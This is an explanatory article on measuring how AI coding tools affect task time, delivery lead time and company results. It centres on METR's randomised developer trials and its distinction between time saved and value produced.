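# AI coding tools and software delivery: measuring task speed, delivery time and company results

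## How software gets built, and what can be timed

AI coding tools are programs that write and change computer code using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software was one of the first fields to adopt generative AI, and by mid-2026 few professional programmers worked without it. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 of them between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used AI agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use in April, at 37%, up from 14% a year earlier, but its respondents also included students, academics and executives. On GitHub, the dominant website for storing and sharing code, more than 40% of code submissions in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September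 GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

None of these figures measures whether software reaches its users sooner or whether the companies that write it earn more. GitHub's totals count activity and don't measure the quality of the resulting software. People use the same word, productivity, for the speed of coding, the pace of delivery and the results of a company. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how software is built.

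### From request to release

Suppose the customers of an online bookshop want to download their receipts. On a Monday, day 1, someone in customer support records the request as an issue, an entry in the team's shared list of tasks. Nobody works on it for two weeks because other requests are ahead of it.

On day 15 a product manager, who decides what the product should do, takes up the issue with a designer. They spend two days settling where the button goes and what a receipt should show if the customer has returned a book. The programmer who will build it is busy with other work, so the design waits until day 22.

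The coding takes twelve working hours, spread over days 22 and 23. The programmer works on a branch, a separate line of the code where unfinished changes cannot affect colleagues' work. A commit records a set of related changes with a short description, and the team can reverse it later if it turns out to be a mistake. The programmer makes the first commit on day 23 and opens a pull request that afternoon, which submits the changes for review before they become part of the product. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, reviewers can discuss the changes line by line, while automated checks test the code and try to build a working program from it.

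The automated checks take minutes. The reviewer, another programmer with their own work, takes longer, reading the code on day 25 and asking for two corrections. The author, who has meanwhile started on the next feature, spends two more hours making them on day 26. After the weekend, on day 29, the reviewer approves the code and the author merges the branch into the main version, which the whole team shares. Nobody was working on receipts for most of that week.

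A tester tries the button on day 30 and finds nothing wrong. (Many teams test before the merge, or automate nearly all of their testing.) This team releases a new version only every second Tuesday, so the finished feature waits until day 37. A release is a version of the software made available to users, usually with a number and a list of changes. Deployment means putting new code into production, the live system that customers use. For a website, release and deployment usually happen at the same time.

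Researchers who want to measure this process count what it leaves behind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and arranged their output in six layers. At the bottom are lines of code, which make up files. Above those come commits, then pull requests, then whole projects, and at the top releases. Each step up takes some effort of its own, for checking, coordination and design decisions. The numbers also thin out on the way. Programmers who adopted an AI tool in 2022 had averaged about 18 commits a week beforehand, but only 1.6 pull requests and 1.2 releases. (A few very busy people pull these averages up. The median was between four and five commits.)

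### Three generations of tools

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which suggest code while the programmer types. The standard example is Copilot, which GitHub released to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, after a trial period, for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Copilot reads the code and comments around the cursor and suggests the next line or a longer block. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing, and stays at the keyboard throughout.

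Chat came next, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Programmers asked it to explain unfamiliar code or find an error, and copied its answers into their editor by hand until September 2023, when Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, built chat into the programming window. Demirer and colleagues do not treat chat as a separate generation, partly because people use it for so much besides code. Some studies call both autocomplete and chat "assistants". Others use the word more broadly. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, applies "AI assistants" to everything from predictive text to agents working in the background. Findings about "assistants" from different sources can therefore concern quite different tools.

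Interactive agents, which some papers call "sync agents", arrived in early 2025. The programmer types a request in plain language, watches the agent write and edit code across files, and approves or redirects the edits. The AI company Anthropic released a preview of one, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer, wrote that day that it was an agent because it could change the code, run the tests and then change the code again. Anthropic promised in its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, to keep the user "in the loop at every step".

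A programmer can give an autonomous agent a task and leave it to work alone until it returns a pull request. Some papers call this an "async agent" for that reason. OpenAI launched Codex, a service of this kind, on 16 May 2025. Each task ran on a remote computer loaded with a copy of the customer's code and took between 1 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). A programmer could run several tasks at once. OpenAI told users that they had to review all of the agent's code themselves before using it. On 19 May, GitHub introduced an agent that programmers could assign to an issue as they would assign a colleague.

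The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since become less clear, because Claude Code and Codex can each work either way. In practice, the two modes differ in the size of the task and how closely someone watches the work.

The generations differ more clearly in how far along the process they reach. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Interactive agents produce lines and whole files, and give some help with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce the commits and pull requests too. None of the three assembles projects or puts out releases. In the bookshop project, then, the tools act mainly on days 22 and 23 and on the corrections of day 26, and coding takes up only part of the project's time.

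### Five quantities

Task time is the working time one person needs to finish a defined piece of coding, excluding any waiting. For the receipts it was twelve hours, or fourteen with the corrections.

Lead time is the elapsed time from the start of a piece of work until users have it, and here waiting does count. The product manager and the designer started on day 15 and customers got their button on day 37, so the lead time was 22 days. (The customer who asked on day 1 would say 36.)

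Throughput is the number of units of work a team finishes per week or month. The choice of unit matters because a team can double its pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Releases and finished features are harder to inflate this way, though not impossible.

The other two measure the company rather than the programming team. Labour productivity is output or value added per worker or per hour worked. Value added is sales minus what the company paid other firms for goods and services. Profit is revenue minus all costs, including wages and AI tool subscriptions. If the bookshop's programmers build twice as many features but customers buy no more books, throughput doubles, value added per worker does not rise, and profit falls by the price of the tools.

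A team's throughput can rise without its lead time getting shorter. In another invented example, a team of ten programmers finishes ten features a week. Each feature takes one week to code and then spends three weeks in review, testing and waiting for a release. An AI tool then halves the coding time. The programmers use some of the freed hours to start more features and some to review each other's work, and the team now finishes twelve features a week. But more features are also queuing for review and testing, which adds half a week to the time each one spends there, so the lead time is still four weeks.

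| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding time per feature | 1 week | ½ week |
| Review, testing and waiting | 3 weeks | 3½ weeks |
| Lead time, from the start of coding | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Features finished per week | 10 | 12 |
| Features in progress | 40 | 48 |

Task time has halved and throughput is up by a fifth, but customers still wait four weeks on average. The last three rows are related by Little's law, a rule from the study of queues. As long as the queue is neither growing nor shrinking, average lead time equals the number of items in progress divided by the number finished per week. That was 40 divided by 10 before, and it is 48 divided by 12 now. Lead time falls only if throughput grows faster than the number of items in progress.

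An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a company where pull requests and commits are rising. Management is pleased, but then somebody asks why features marked "in progress" six weeks ago are still unfinished.

### The four delivery measures

Many companies already track delivery with a set of measures that DORA has used since its first study in 2014. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, traces how the definitions have moved. The four classic ones are:

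- Deployment frequency: how often a team puts changes into production.
- Lead time for changes: the time from committing a change to having it run in production.
- Change failure rate: the share of deployments that go wrong badly enough to need immediate repair, by undoing the change or rushing out a fix.
- Recovery time: how long the team takes to restore service after a failure.

In 2023 DORA narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a deployment, leaving out events such as a power cut at a data centre. In 2024 it added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production. It now groups recovery time with the first two measures as "throughput", a wider use of the word than the one above.

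DORA measures lead time from the commit, so it leaves out the coding and everything else before that point. The bookshop's receipts took 22 days from the start of work, but only 14 by DORA's measure, from day 23 to day 37. If an AI tool halved the coding time, the first commit would come on day 22. With the release still on its fixed Tuesday, customers would notice no difference, but lead time by DORA's measure would rise to 15 days.

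Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, advises applying the metrics to one application at a time, because a phone app and a mainframe system are too different to compare fairly. Harvey also warns against turning the metrics into targets, since teams will then find ways to game them.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which programmers or tasks get the AI tool, then compare results. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in everything except the tool. If the results differ by more than chance would readily produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the tool.

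Often some programmers adopt a tool before others without any random assignment. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change among early adopters and subtracts the change over the same period among people who adopted later or not at all. If early adopters go from 10 commits a week to 16 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 commits a week.

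The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the tool. This may not hold, because programmers tend to try new tools when they are busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same point one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because by 2025 a supposed non-adopter might well have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

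Either design yields an estimate, and a confidence interval gives a sense of how far chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, a stated share of those intervals (usually 95%) would contain the true value. Trials of task time disagree, including two by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In its trial of early 2025, as O'Reilly recounts, programmers took 19% longer with AI, and the interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the whole range indicated a slowdown. When some of the same programmers took part again later that year, they took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, so the result was consistent with the tools making no difference.

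## Task time: how much faster a single piece of coding gets

METR's two trials came late in a series of experiments that began with autocomplete. The earlier results were much more favorable to the tools, partly because of the tasks researchers assigned.

### The autocomplete years

The most quoted figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked freelance programmers recruited through Upwork to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those who had Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Less experienced programmers gained more. The confidence interval is very wide, from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

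In these papers, "50% faster" usually means taking half the time, and so working at twice the speed. The 55.8% reduction in time means working at about 2.3 times the speed.

Writing a basic web server is close to an ideal task for a language model because it had two advantages that most programming work lacks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training, and that the participants could see the automated tests their program had to pass.

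A Google experiment used a task closer to its engineers' daily work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's full-time engineers the same complex task and randomly assigned some of them to use three AI features available at Google in the summer of 2024. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, again with a wide confidence interval. Those who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. This is somewhat at odds with the larger gains for beginners in the Upwork experiment, although hours per day and years of experience are different measures.

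Another much-cited figure, 26%, measures how many more tasks developers completed, not how much faster they finished each one. *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 people in total. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that developers who got the AI tool completed 26.08% more tasks. Less experienced developers again gained most. The AI in these experiments was weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

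Cui and colleagues counted the tasks people finished over months in their normal jobs, but did not time them. Task counts and completion time are different outcomes, as Vella and Blincoe (2026) note in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. If everyone worked the same hours and the tasks stayed the same size, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less working time for each. But a tool can also raise the count by leading people to split their work into smaller pull requests, or to spend more of the day coding and less on other duties. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the results of other field experiments as split, with some finding no significant change in merged pull requests.

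### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to time real tasks, with a fixed definition of what was being timed. They recruited 16 experienced programmers from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, having contributed for five years and made 1,500 commits on average. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

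Each programmer listed tasks they already wanted to do for the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up anything longer than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task. Because they had listed the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more tasks. Each programmer also worked under both conditions, so a few unusually fast people could not all end up in one group.

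Coin flips assigned 136 tasks to be done with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, which by then had an interactive agent as well as chat, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still search the web but had to switch off generative AI, including autocomplete. For each task, they submitted a pull request, made any corrections the reviewer asked for, and reported their own working time before and after the review. The measure therefore includes time spent on corrections but not the reviewer's time.

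Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, after Becker and colleagues used the programmers' forecasts to correct for differences in task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by those forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder.

### Feeling faster

The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the tasks, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed about 80.

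Outsiders' predictions were worse. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. On average, the economists expected time savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts expected 38%.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So a poor general sense of time doesn't explain their error about how AI would affect task times.

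Screen recordings suggest how such an error could arise. The researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their checks. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They also spent somewhat more time doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Neither is enough by itself to explain the slowdown, because the extra time in a task that takes 19% longer is 16% of the total.

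A programmer can spend less time typing code and still take longer to finish the task. In Vella and Blincoe's survey, 82% of professional engineers reported spending less time writing code. That may well be accurate, but it isn't evidence that they finished tasks faster. Some of METR's participants also found that work took less effort with AI, and people may think a task took less time because it felt easier. This explanation is a guess, and METR's trial did not test it.

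### Which explanations METR tested

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys, the recordings and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. With only 246 tasks from 16 people, any subset is small, and the researchers call this analysis speculative.

Misplaced optimism is one of the five. The programmers were free to stop using AI if they noticed it slowing them down, but they believed it was saving them time and kept using it.

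The developers' familiarity with the code seems the strongest explanation for the slowdown, because it fits so much of the other evidence. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks that required little documentation. The same developers found AI useful on unfamiliar work. One who had never worked with Git hooks (small programs that run automatically at points such as a commit) estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another asked AI about tests and learned of a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known existed.

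The remaining three concern the tools. First, participants said that in very large projects AI edited the wrong places and made odd changes elsewhere that took time to find and remove. Second, it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One programmer knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found such knowledge hard to convey to the model. Third, its output was unreliable. Programmers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, three quarters said they read every line, and all said they had to modify the code. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before discarding the changes and writing the solution by hand.

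The evidence weighs against several obvious objections to the trial. Programmers who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed still had a slowdown of 24%, so struggling with a new editor probably doesn't explain the result. Rule-breaking appears to have been rare, as the researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. When AI was allowed, programmers used it in 83.6% of the recorded tasks. They mostly used models that were among the best at the time, and other ways of measuring and calculating the effect gave similar answers.

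It is less clear whether extra work explains some of the slowdown. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. Some of this could be useful work beyond the original plan, or it could be wordier code that does the same job. Programmers who said AI had led them to widen their tasks slowed down less than the rest, which counts against extra work as the cause, although this relies on their own reports.

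It is also unclear whether lack of practice contributed to the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before the trial. Those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours with it, but the trial provides little evidence about someone with a thousand hours. Programmers who rely heavily on AI may also have been less willing to sign up for a trial that would take it away half the time, though this was a minor concern in early 2025.

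### The second trial, and why METR distrusts it

By the end of that year it was a major one. METR had started another trial in August 2025, with the same random assignment and newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results and gave the reasons not to rely on them.

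The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the original 16, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so their result is also consistent with no effect.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, saw posts that presented this as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure is the more favourable of two uncertain numbers and excludes the 47 new developers who make up most of the sample. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled all the data METR had released and found a 6% saving.

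However, the study probably underestimated the saving, mainly because a growing share of developers declined to take part rather than do half their tasks without AI. These developers had the highest hopes for AI, so if their hopes had any basis, their absence made the measured saving too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of the same people to decline.

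Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has one of these twenty-hour jobs and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no saving.

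Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people mainly abandoned the tasks that were most tedious by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks were the quicker ones, and the comparison again understates the time AI saves.

Running several agents at once makes the recorded task times unreliable. A developer would start an agent and work on an unrelated task while it ran. Counting the whole period towards the first task made its time with AI too long and the saving too small, while leaving out the occasional minutes spent checking on the agent had the opposite effect. The totals don't show which happened more.

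Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The times understate the benefit if AI-assisted work came with more tests, and overstate it if that work was sloppier. Some developers had begun choosing different kinds of task that suited agents. A large time saving on those tasks would overstate the saving on the work they used to do.

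METR thinks that the refusals and the withheld tasks matter most, and that its estimates are therefore likely a lower bound. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

TFD roughly estimated the effect of the missing tasks and developers. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing ones showed similarly high savings, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because the method uses only tasks that developers submitted, and they held back the kind of job that AI cuts from twenty hours to two.

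### Trials with newer tools

The remedies METR proposed in February included giving everyone the same task, so that nobody could withhold tasks, and keeping each person in one condition throughout. METR's November 2026 pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, does both. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's models.

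People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. The headline speed uplift of 1.8 is eight divided by 4.4.

The 1.8 is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. Nobody in the comparison worked without AI, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without it. If Opus 4.6 had doubled an unaided person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would have multiplied it by 3.6. If Opus 4.6 had made people take 19% longer, the slowdown measured with AI tools in early 2025, the figure for Fable 5 would be about 1.5. The pilot does suggest that results for one model can go out of date quickly, at least on a task like this, where a programmer can run the script and see at once whether a change made it faster.

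Two other papers from 2026 do include people working without AI, and they report opposite results. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small two-day trial at one company, in which developers did some tasks with an agent and others without. On the first day, the agent helped nobody finish sooner. Developers using it completed only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit. On one 60-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 38 and 42 minutes. Nobody finished a documentation task in time, but the versions written with the agent partly worked and the others did not. With only two people on each side of a task, one person's performance could change the result.

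*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compares 62 developers using AI with 14 who did not, on Java and Python tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every part. However, the comparison group is small, and finishing more within 25 minutes is not quite the same as needing less time for a whole task. Both papers are weak evidence compared with METR's trials, and neither can give a general figure for the tools of late 2026.

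### Does the 2025 slowdown mean that the tools do not help?

In 2025, METR found that a group of 16 programmers worked more slowly with AI. The slowdown held up under most of the researchers' checks, and it is good evidence that skilled people can lose time to AI without noticing. People often go further and conclude that the tools do not help.

The argument is also weak because it depends on those programmers being typical of programmers in general, and they had five years' experience with the same code. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in code that the programmer doesn't know, which is roughly where the Upwork experiment found them. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates that repeat trials could plausibly show anything from 55% less time to 193% more, if effects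 varied as much between them as they do in medicine and economics. That range depends heavily on the borrowed assumption about variation, but it is a good reason not to generalize from one trial of 16 people to the whole profession.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in the 2025 trial had limited capabilities and that programmers used it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working autonomously, could often write the core of a solution for these same projects, but it tended to leave out documentation and important tests. Newer models have come out in the nearly two years since, and the refusals in the second trial suggest that developers thought these models were better. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the first group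 also believed that AI was saving them time. Still, turning down paid work on one's own project is stronger evidence than a survey answer, and the second trial's estimates, though flawed, lean towards a time saving.

Finally, a tool can help a programmer even when a task takes longer, which the argument leaves out. The programmer might reasonably accept a slower task in return for less effort or better tests. When agents run in parallel, the time recorded for one task is also a poor measure of what the programmer got done in the meantime. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

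## Time saved versus value produced

People who get a faster tool tend to change what they work on. The question "how much faster are you with AI?" then has more than one correct answer, because they could time the work they used to do or the work they do now. Either figure may not match the increase in the value of their work.

### Three kinds of uplift

In a note from May 2026, METR calls the tasks that fill a typical day before AI is available "old tasks". "New tasks" are the ones people choose once they can use AI, though not all of them need involve it. The note defines three measures:

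- Uplift on old tasks: the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks: the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value: the value of what someone produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, when they are free to change tasks.

In METR's example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but not for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

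The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 50%.

The uplift in value depends on how much documents and pull requests are worth together. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under this formula, pull requests are worth nothing without documents, and splitting the day equally between them is the best choice both before and after AI. With that split, AI raises value from 4 (the square root of 4 × 4) to about 5.66 (the square root of 4 × 8), an uplift of 41%.

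The three figures differ more as the speedup grows. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Pull requests 2× as fast | Pull requests 5× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Daily output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Old tasks: time without and with AI | 8 hours, 6 hours | 8 hours, 4.8 hours |
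| New tasks: time without and with AI | 12 hours, 8 hours | 24 hours, 8 hours |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

### Why value comes in the middle

With AI, the engineer in the first case could have kept the old mix of work and written five and a third documents and five and a third pull requests in eight hours, producing a third more value than before. The engineer chose to write four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much. AI therefore increased the value of the day's work by at least 33%.

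The engineer's choice before AI sets the upper limit. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours by hand, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight. The engineer chose to write four of each instead, so the old day's work was worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's. The new day's work can therefore be worth at most 50% more than the old day's.

Economists know this argument from measuring prices. To find out how much a fall in prices is worth to households, a statistician can price the basket of goods they bought before the fall (a Laspeyres index) or after it (a Paasche index). The old basket understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of buying more of whatever became cheaper, while the new basket overstates the gain because it includes things households would not have bought at the old prices. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the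 true change in the cost of living lies between the two. In METR's version, hours take the place of money, and the time needed for a task takes the place of its price.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the conditions under which the ranking holds. The person must divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce the most value, which requires knowing how long each task takes with and without AI. Doubling the amount of every task must also double the value. If value grows more slowly than output, for example because a company has little use for twice as much of everything, the uplift in value can be even smaller than the uplift on old tasks.

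The ranking can also fail if people misjudge their own speedup. Suppose AI doesn't help the engineer with documents or pull requests, but the engineer believes it makes pull requests much faster and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. Both time measures show no uplift. Output is now two documents and six pull requests, worth about 3.46 instead of 4, a 13% fall. The programmers METR studied in early 2025 misjudged AI at least this badly, since they felt faster while working more slowly.

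People may also spend time on AI that doesn't pay off yet because they want to learn or, as Kwa (2026) suggests, because writing code has become more fun. There is also no standard way to divide a day into tasks. METR accepts that some of these complications could even make the uplift smaller on new tasks than on old ones.

The difference between time saved and value produced affects how to read the trials of task time. In early 2025, AI did not seem to change programmers' choice of tasks much, so time saved was probably a fairly good guide to value. By the second trial, developers were choosing and withholding tasks with AI in mind, so the tasks were probably somewhere between those they would have done without AI and those they would choose with it. METR warns that the time differences in that trial may not represent differences in value.

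### Cadillac tasks

Time saved and value produced differ most for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", after an analogy in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. Someone who now buys the Cadillac has a better car, but hasn't saved the whole difference in price, because at the old prices they would have bought the Toyota.

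Cunningham and Whitfill's formal note includes a personal example. One of them started building apps for his own use with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model could produce a working one on the first attempt. Earlier tools had made the job easier, but not enough to make it worth the effort. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, which could feel like an enormous rise in productivity. But he had written almost no personal software before, which Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that the apps were worth little to him compared with the time they used to require. With tasks like these, the time uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor.

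A few such tasks can distort the measure of a whole day's work. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would have taken eight hours without it. Counted by how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT, an eight-hour day then contains about 16 hours of work, half of it from those five minutes.

In discussing what an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic meant for its researchers, Kwa lists barely useful code that METR staff would not have written by hand. Examples include code to chart how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and code to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

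Cadillac tasks have some value, at least if people choose their work sensibly. Someone who spends an hour on one could have spent that hour writing important code by hand, so the result should be worth at least as much as an hour of that code. Kwa observes that most METR staff speed up by less than 25 times on these tasks. If a task would have taken 25 hours without AI, each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of important coding. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if people choose the task because it is fun.

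Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This work included interactive dashboards. But work that is new because of AI isn't necessarily a Cadillac task, since the 27% also included tests and documentation, which can be quite valuable but which people often skip because they are tedious.

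### What users report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students, how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. Their median estimate for the change in speed was 3x, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. Those questions asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI; how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement; and what fraction of the value the respondent could have produced without AI. On one of these questions, respondents also estimated 1.3x for a year earlier and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

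The speed uplift exceeded the value uplift, as the theory predicts, but METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours, the academic would have done 156 hours' worth of work in 40, a speed uplift of 3.9.

The sample is a weak point. METR found most respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who finished a long survey about AI may well have had unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of the respondents, $200 on average.

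METR also checked whether each respondent's answers were consistent. It scored responses for contradictions and impossible answers, such as more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, and removed the 10 worst of 359. Only about a third of respondents had none of these problems. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, but answers about time and about the fraction of value did not roughly match, as they should have.

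Even consistent answers can be wrong. METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly programmers had judged their own speed in the 2025 trial. METR weakly leans towards thinking that this knowledge made its employees' answers more accurate.

The very high answers look doubtful. METR reviewed in detail the responses of the seven people who gave figures of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described results that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspects that this increased output more than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers have almost no effect on the median of 349 answers, so this review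 leaves open whether the typical respondent exaggerated too.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Another way to measure uplift is to estimate how long the work people did with an agent would have taken them without one. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results by hand. METR told it to ignore failed attempts and time spent setting up the agent. To measure time spent with AI, METR counted each ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if several agents were running.

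By this method, the staff were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with Claude Code. METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true uplift.

METR's speedup figures may overstate the value produced, partly because they include "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. One staff member assessed eight pull requests by hand and found that three and a half were work of this kind, making up about 47% of the estimated time. The staff are also specialists, who would have needed less time than a generic experienced engineer. The language model's time estimates were higher than the human ones in most of the 34 cases METR could compare, and were typically off by a factor of two or three. When several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days, all their answers were below the study's figures.

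The speedups apply only to time spent with Claude Code. Someone who codes at four times the usual speed for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so their speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times. The Claude Code speedup is only a soft upper bound on the speedup across all work, because the same person might gain even more from AI in work that the transcripts don't cover, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

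The person with the highest figure, about 11.6, had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, and a trial in which people do one task at a time would not measure that saving. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, and seven people are too few to tell.

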